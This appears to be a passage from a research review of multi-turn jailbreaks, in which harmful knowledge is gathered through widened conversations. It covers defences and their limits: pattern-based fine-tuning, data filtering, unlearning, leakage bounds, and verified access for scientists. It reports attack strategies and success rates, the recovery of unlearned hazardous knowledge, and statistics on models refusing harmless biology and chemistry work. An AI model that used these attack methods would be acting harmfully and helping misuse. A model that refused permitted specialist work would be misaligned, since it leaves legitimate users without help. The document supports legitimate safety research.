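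Later work refines how answers are graded or how the model answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scores both a model's answer and its private reasoning from 1 to 5, and gives a 2 to text that essentially refuses but leaks a minor risky detail. A grader using this scale would detect the hint about fruit pulp. But the grader needs a harmful request to compare the answer with, and a widened conversation may never contain one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's existing refusal boundary and steers its answers towards explanations and constructive alternatives. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) evaluates safe completion on sets of dual-use prompts.

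### Protection against strategies absent from training

Developers can't train a model against every conversational strategy, so a defence is much more useful if it works on unfamiliar ones. Nihal and colleagues tested this with their five conversation patterns. They fine-tuned models on 150 harmful conversations, each paired with a refusal, that followed one pattern, and on 150 harmless conversations with the same structure. They then attacked the models with all five patterns.

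The table gives success rates against Vicuna-13B before and after training on the information-seeking pattern, averaged over the ten categories of harm.

| Pattern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking (used in training) | 86% | 31% |
| Personal experience | 80% | 44% |
| Technical education | 83% | 45% |
| Problem solving | 86% | 50% |
| Hypothetical scenario | 86% | 53% |

Robustness to one pattern partly generalized to others in Nihal and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it does not. Attack success fell by 55 points on the trained pattern and by an average of 36 on the rest, so about two-thirds of the protection carried over. The proportion was about half on Mistral-7B and about three-fifths on Llama-3-8B, which they trained on the personal pattern.

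Partial protection is still a problem because attackers can choose which pattern to use. Someone who switched to a hypothetical scenario would succeed against the trained Vicuna more than half the time. Technical education is the pattern most similar to information seeking, but its success rate fell only slightly more than that of personal stories. Some of the general decline may reflect a more cautious model, which can't be ruled out because the researchers don't report how often it refused harmless conversations. All three models are small and fairly old.

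MUSE-D had similarly uneven results against single-message attacks, which were absent from its training. On Llama-3-70B, it reduced the success rate of the prompt-rewriting method PAIR from 22% to zero. The success rate of CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, fell only from 59% to 48.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks in other languages were as successful as before.

A defence against topic expansion alone would probably do little to stop an attacker with several strategies. Yan and colleagues' automated attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 35.8% of the HarmBench requests when it used all three of its strategies, and still succeeded on 30.0% when they removed expansion and kept the other two.

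The alternative is to train on what conversations have in common. One method, also called *TRACE* but unrelated to the conversation assessments described earlier, trains only on single requests and answers and is then tested against multi-turn attacks. If such training transfers well, developers won't need examples of every conversation pattern. The paper notes that safety training often reduces a model's general ability and makes it refuse harmless requests, so a fair comparison has to measure both effects.

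### Keeping hazardous texts out of the training data

A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, whatever the conversation. This is the main attraction of data filtering, in which developers remove hazardous documents before training. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 paper that also produced the cleaner set of biology questions, gives the strongest published evidence for data filtering. Its filter first searches for documents containing suspicious terms, then uses a classifier to select which of them to remove.

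The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous parts of biology and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. When people tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. This durability is especially valuable for open-weight models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

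The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than leading models, which can reason much better from what they know, so these tests can't rule out that a larger model could work out some of what the filter removed.

### Unlearning and what remains afterwards

Developers with a finished model can try unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced an influential method along with its questions. It uses one collection of hazardous texts and another of ordinary texts. On the hazardous texts, training pushes the model's internal representations towards meaningless values, and on the ordinary texts it keeps them close to the originals:

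loss = (distance from meaningless values on hazardous text) + α × (distance from the original values on ordinary text)

The constant α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary knowledge. The method greatly reduced scores on the hazardous questions and largely preserved general ability. But scores also fell in virology and computer security, the ordinary subjects closest to the targeted material.

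Nihal and colleagues tested a simpler kind of unlearning on their conversation patterns. It makes the model worse at producing 120 harmful examples while preserving its performance on 180 safe ones. The table shows how many percentage points this unlearning and their fine-tuning each took off the attack success rate.

| Model | Trained pattern: fine-tuning | Trained pattern: unlearning | Other patterns: fine-tuning | Other patterns: unlearning |
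|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 55 | 55 | 38 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 59 | 58 | 30 | 39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48 | 49 | 30 | 36 |

Unlearning did about as well as fine-tuning on the trained pattern and better on the others. But it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8% to 12% on harmless prompts, compared with less than 2% for fine-tuning. Because the test counted successful attacks, it shows that the models gave fewer harmful answers but doesn't establish that they had lost the underlying knowledge.

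Researchers can often recover knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2025), Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), restored most of the hazardous abilities that the WMDP method had appeared to remove. In these cases, unlearning had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach. This still offers some protection in a hosted product, where users can only send messages, but much less when users have the model itself.

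### Why the pieces survive

If Larkfield retrains its assistant without any document that names tamarind as the souring ingredient, the assistant can no longer reveal it directly, even if every refusal fails. But it can still give the four permitted answers that narrowed the cook's list to one ingredient, so the cook can identify tamarind by asking the same questions again.

Larkfield could also remove the founder's biography and the delivery calendar, but its staff and customers use them. Chemistry and biology have the same problem on a much larger scale. A model without general reaction chemistry or basic microbiology can't teach either subject, yet a user would broaden a conversation through these same fields. A filter that removes only the most dangerous documents keeps almost all of this material.

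According to Liao and colleagues' theorem, as models improve, their risk approaches a level set by the training data. Removing a dangerous document lowers that level if the document contained information that appears nowhere else in the data, but the level may hardly change if the remaining texts contain the same information in separate pieces.

Filtering could still make topic expansion harder. A model trained without the restricted information can't confirm a guess, hint at the answer in a partial refusal, or choose examples that point to the right ingredient. The user would have to find the connection, or get a capable model to find it in the collected answers.

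Tests of single facts therefore aren't enough to show how well removal works against topic expansion. The WMDP questions are more informative than most because they cover neighbouring knowledge, so a filtered model that does badly on them has also lost some of the pieces. A more direct test would run the same widened conversations on a filtered and an unfiltered model and compare how much a reader learned from each. It would also have to check what students and specialists could still learn from the filtered model.

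## What protection costs legitimate specialists, and verified access

Any defence against accumulation withholds something from honest users, because the clues an attacker collects are ordinary facts that other people need. If Larkfield's assistant stops explaining why fruit pulps darken a sauce, it denies the rival cook a clue, but it also can't help a customer whose home-made chutney has turned brown. Providers can't remove this loss, but they can choose how to spread it, for instance by checking who is asking.

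### A guaranteed limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues define information censorship, a guarantee that limits how much leaked information can accumulate across questions. The provider chooses a limit ε and ensures that *k* questions leak at most ε on average about any restricted answer. The limit must hold for the most effective questions and the best-informed attacker the provider plans for.

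They also give a method that keeps a single exchange within the limit, inspired by a technique for protecting people who answer surveys. In this randomized-response mechanism, the model gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply:

*t* = ε / (largest expected leakage from one exchange)

If the fraction is above 1, the model always answers.

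Suppose Larkfield sets ε at 0.02 nats. Its assistant already refuses to name the souring ingredient, and the most revealing answer it will give rules out half of the ingredients on a cook's list. For a cook with 16 equally likely ingredients, the expected leakage is 0.043 nats, about half of the 0.09 nats the cook gained from the founder's biography. This is an average over two cases that the cook considers equally likely, and in one of them the answer rules out tamarind and leaks nothing.

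| Best-informed cook that Larkfield plans for | Expected leakage of one answer (nats) | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ingredients on the list | 0.043 | 46% |
| 4 ingredients left | 0.17 | 12% |
| 2 ingredients left | 0.35 | 6% |

The customer with the brown chutney, who has no interest in the secret, faces the same lottery. If Larkfield plans for a cook with two ingredients left, that customer gets an answer 6% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the mechanism multiplies an exchange's expected usefulness by *t*, assuming an empty reply is worth nothing to an honest user.

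A better mechanism might waste fewer answers, but they also prove a trade-off for every mechanism that meets the limit. From one exchange, an honest user with their own question can learn at most the sum of ε, the part of their question that the restricted answer would leave unanswered, and whatever the exchange reveals about permitted conclusions.

A customer who asks how long the sauce keeps can therefore still learn a lot, because knowing the souring ingredient wouldn't settle the question. A customer with a tamarind allergy who asks whether the sauce is safe is much worse off. The restricted answer would settle that question completely, so the second term is zero. Specialists are probably in this position more often than other users because their questions are closer to the restricted ones.

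### What the guarantee requires

A provider can apply the mechanism only if it knows every restricted question and its correct answers. Larkfield can list these because it has just one secret. Nobody has a complete list for chemistry or biology, and such a list would itself be dangerous.

The provider also has to decide what attackers might already believe. In the table, this choice alone changes the share of questions answered by a factor of eight. A cautious provider would plan for a well-informed attacker and answer very little.

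The proof also assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. If Larkfield used the lottery only for subjects related to the secret, the cook could learn which subjects matter by noticing which ones get empty replies. Using it for every subject would prevent this, but the assistant would then also withhold answers about unrelated subjects such as cheesecake.

Finally, the guarantee covers only a fixed number of questions. Even if the assistant answers just 6% of the time, a cook who asks the same question 39 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. To cap total leakage, a provider has to divide the cap among all the questions it allows, so allowing 100 instead of 10 cuts *t* to a tenth. It also has to stop people from getting a new allowance by opening another account.

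No provider could meet these conditions for a whole science. The mechanism is more useful for explaining why protection burdens legitimate specialists than for designing a product.

### How often models refuse harmless biology

Today's safeguards refuse some requests that a model should answer, an error known as over-refusal. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions written by 15 experts to 52 models. They class 144 as harmless, including some general questions about risky subjects, and the other 398 as ones a model should refuse to answer for the general public.

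Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were the Claude models that were best at refusing the risky ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions but also 23.7% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes clustered in subjects close to the boundary. Refusing more risky questions doesn't always mean refusing more harmless ones. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5% in May, while its results on the harmless ones changed by at most about two percentage points.

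Short questions are only part of a specialist's work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein-design tasks in three versions that differed in the target protein. In the harmless version, the target was an ordinary human protein. The table compares refusals of these tasks with refusals of the harmless questions in BioTIER.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmless design tasks refused |
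|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 91.5% |

A model that seems permissive when answering questions can thus be almost useless for research tasks. However, the figure for Kimi K2.6 may be a result of how the researchers accessed or scored the model. The same model refused fewer than 30% of the risky questions in BioTIER, so it would be odd for it to reject nearly all harmless protein design.

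Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless tasks, and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many. Both versions refused every task in the most sensitive category, so the added strictness brought no measurable benefit in this test. The test didn't include jailbreaks, which the stricter version might resist better.

Weidener and colleagues rate models by how much more often they refuse the sensitive version of a task than the harmless one. Grok 4.20 scored highest, refusing 81.7% of the sensitive tasks and 3.0% of the harmless ones. But the sensitive tasks also describe legitimate research, so a scientist in one of those fields might see the same refusals as a loss.

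*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

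The routine tasks contained more alarming vocabulary, and the researchers had deliberately hidden the hazards, so this result doesn't mean that agents generally prefer dangerous work. But combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the safeguards reacted mainly to wording.

Most of the refusals came from the provider's filters rather than the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. A provider could therefore restore much of this work by relaxing a filter for certain users, without retraining the model. This team and Weidener's team both work for companies in the field, which may have an interest in fewer refusals.

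*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of smells, reports a small example from chemistry. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether certain hazardous compounds have an odour, which people who design protective equipment need to know. Opus 4.5 and the five other model families answered. The refusals reduced Opus 4.6's score by only two correct answers, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

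*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) offers a broader chemistry test, in which 50 of the 282 target molecules are harmless. It has a separate category for responses that reveal something useful before ending in a refusal. That category would help measure accumulation.

None of these tests covers clinical work, so they give no over-refusal rate for doctors or nurses.

### Explaining a harmless purpose

A specialist who gets a refusal can explain why they asked. *Useless but Safe?*, the April 2026 benchmark, measured how much this helps. The researchers took 398 requests that sound harmful, gave each a harmless purpose, and wrote a checklist of the information someone with that purpose would need. They then tested 14 models with simulated users who followed up in different ways.

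The table shows, for four of the models, how much of the checklist each supplied. The last column gives the share of conversations in which a judge rated at least one answer harmful, first for the opening answer alone and then for the whole conversation with clarification.

| Model | First answer | Follow-ups without clarification | Follow-ups with clarification | Conversations with a harmful answer |
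|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Clarifying a legitimate purpose in a follow-up raised an answer's checklist score by about 16 points relative to the model's average, while arguing with the refusal lowered it by about 7, so the gain didn't come just from longer conversations. Thirteen of the 14 models also supplied more after clarification than when the user stated the purpose at the start, but this comparison is less fair because several answers have more room to cover a checklist than one.

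Harmful answers increased much more in some models than in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more useful with only a small increase in harmful answers, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B gave at least one harmful answer in almost two-thirds of conversations. Some increase was likely anyway, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful answer.

The simulated users were all honest, with purposes based on a dataset that human annotators had checked. But a real provider sees only what the user types, so the rival cook could claim to have an allergy. A model that reveals something to an honest user in return for an explanation will also reveal it to a liar who gives the same explanation.

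Training a model to judge the content of its answer more than the user's purpose limits what a user can obtain by explaining that purpose, whether the explanation is true or false.

### Checking who is asking

Under verified access, the provider checks something about the user, such as their position at a research institution, and then relaxes some refusals. This evidence is harder to fake than the typed explanation it replaces. Marshall and colleagues designed their three categories of questions to support such a system.

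| Category | Questions | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| The narrow set of subjects with the highest risk | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |

Several safeguards would stay in place for verified scientists. The model would still refuse questions in the last category, and Marshall and colleagues recommend removing that material from the training data. They also tag questions about pathogens that governments regulate, so that a provider can refuse them even from verified scientists. The provider could also keep monitoring accounts, which would be more reliable if it knew who was using each one.

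Ordinary over-refusal rates understate how much refusals hinder specialists, as the dual-use category shows. If a virologist asks one of those 149 questions and the model declines, the benchmark records a correct refusal, even though the virologist may need the answer for legitimate work. Verified access is meant to give specialists these answers without making them available to everyone.

Verified access can work where a typed explanation fails because credentials are harder for attackers to get than for honest specialists. Suppose 60% of honest specialists can get one, but only 2% of attackers can. Holding a credential then lowers the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 30. Wintermute and colleagues similarly argue that a consumer assistant open to anyone shouldn't have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified life scientists.

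Verified access restricts everyone by default and lifts some restrictions for people who pass a check, whereas OpenAI places extra restrictions on flagged users. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues wrote that verification by institutional affiliation existed in adjacent fields, but that nobody had deployed it systematically for AI biosecurity. They recommend tiered access but haven't tested how well it would work.

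Even a well-run verified-access system would do little against topic expansion by unverified users, because they would broaden the conversation with questions in the harmless category, all of which models are supposed to answer. The provider could restrict that material more tightly for unverified users, but the customer with the brown chutney would then need a credential to ask about fruit pulps.

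### Who gets left out, and who decides

Institutional checks work best for people who already belong to an institution. Students may have no formal research role, and independent researchers may have nobody to vouch for them. In the example above, 40% of honest specialists can't get a credential. If the provider treats the lack of one as evidence of misuse, its estimate of their odds of misuse rises by a factor of almost two and a half, even though their behavior hasn't changed. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for government control of sensitive biological data, points out that significant pathogen research takes place outside government-supported institutions. A provider could accept other evidence, such as a named sponsor or a record of published work, but each additional route gives impostors another way to gain access.

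Credentials can also end up with the wrong person. Marshall and colleagues list sharing and spoofing among the main difficulties, along with institutions' uneven capacity to oversee their members. One stolen login could give an attacker access to everything a verified scientist can see. Shorter sessions and repeated identity checks would reduce this risk but make the service less convenient for laboratories. Identity checks also provide little evidence of intent, so they wouldn't stop a qualified scientist who means to cause harm.

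The remaining objection is that companies would decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Their judgements of what is dangerous already differ widely. In BioTIER, the strictest model refused 96.4% of the risky questions and the most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, refused 5.6%. These judgements can also change without much notice. Between May and July 2026, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on these questions fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. A laboratory that relies on one model could lose access just as quickly if the company made it stricter.

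These differences weaken the safety case for strict access rules at a single company. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, so an attacker refused by one provider could use another model. The answers might be worse, since Marshall and colleagues didn't check their accuracy and note that open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones. They propose a shared definition of dangerous biological content as a minimum standard for all developers, but warn that identical safeguards could have the same blind spots.

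Even under a common standard, each AI company would still decide individual applications. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends that researchers seeking access to government-controlled data have a guaranteed response time and a right of appeal to a neutral arbiter. AI companies could adopt both rules, so that researchers would get a prompt decision and could appeal a rejection to someone outside the company.
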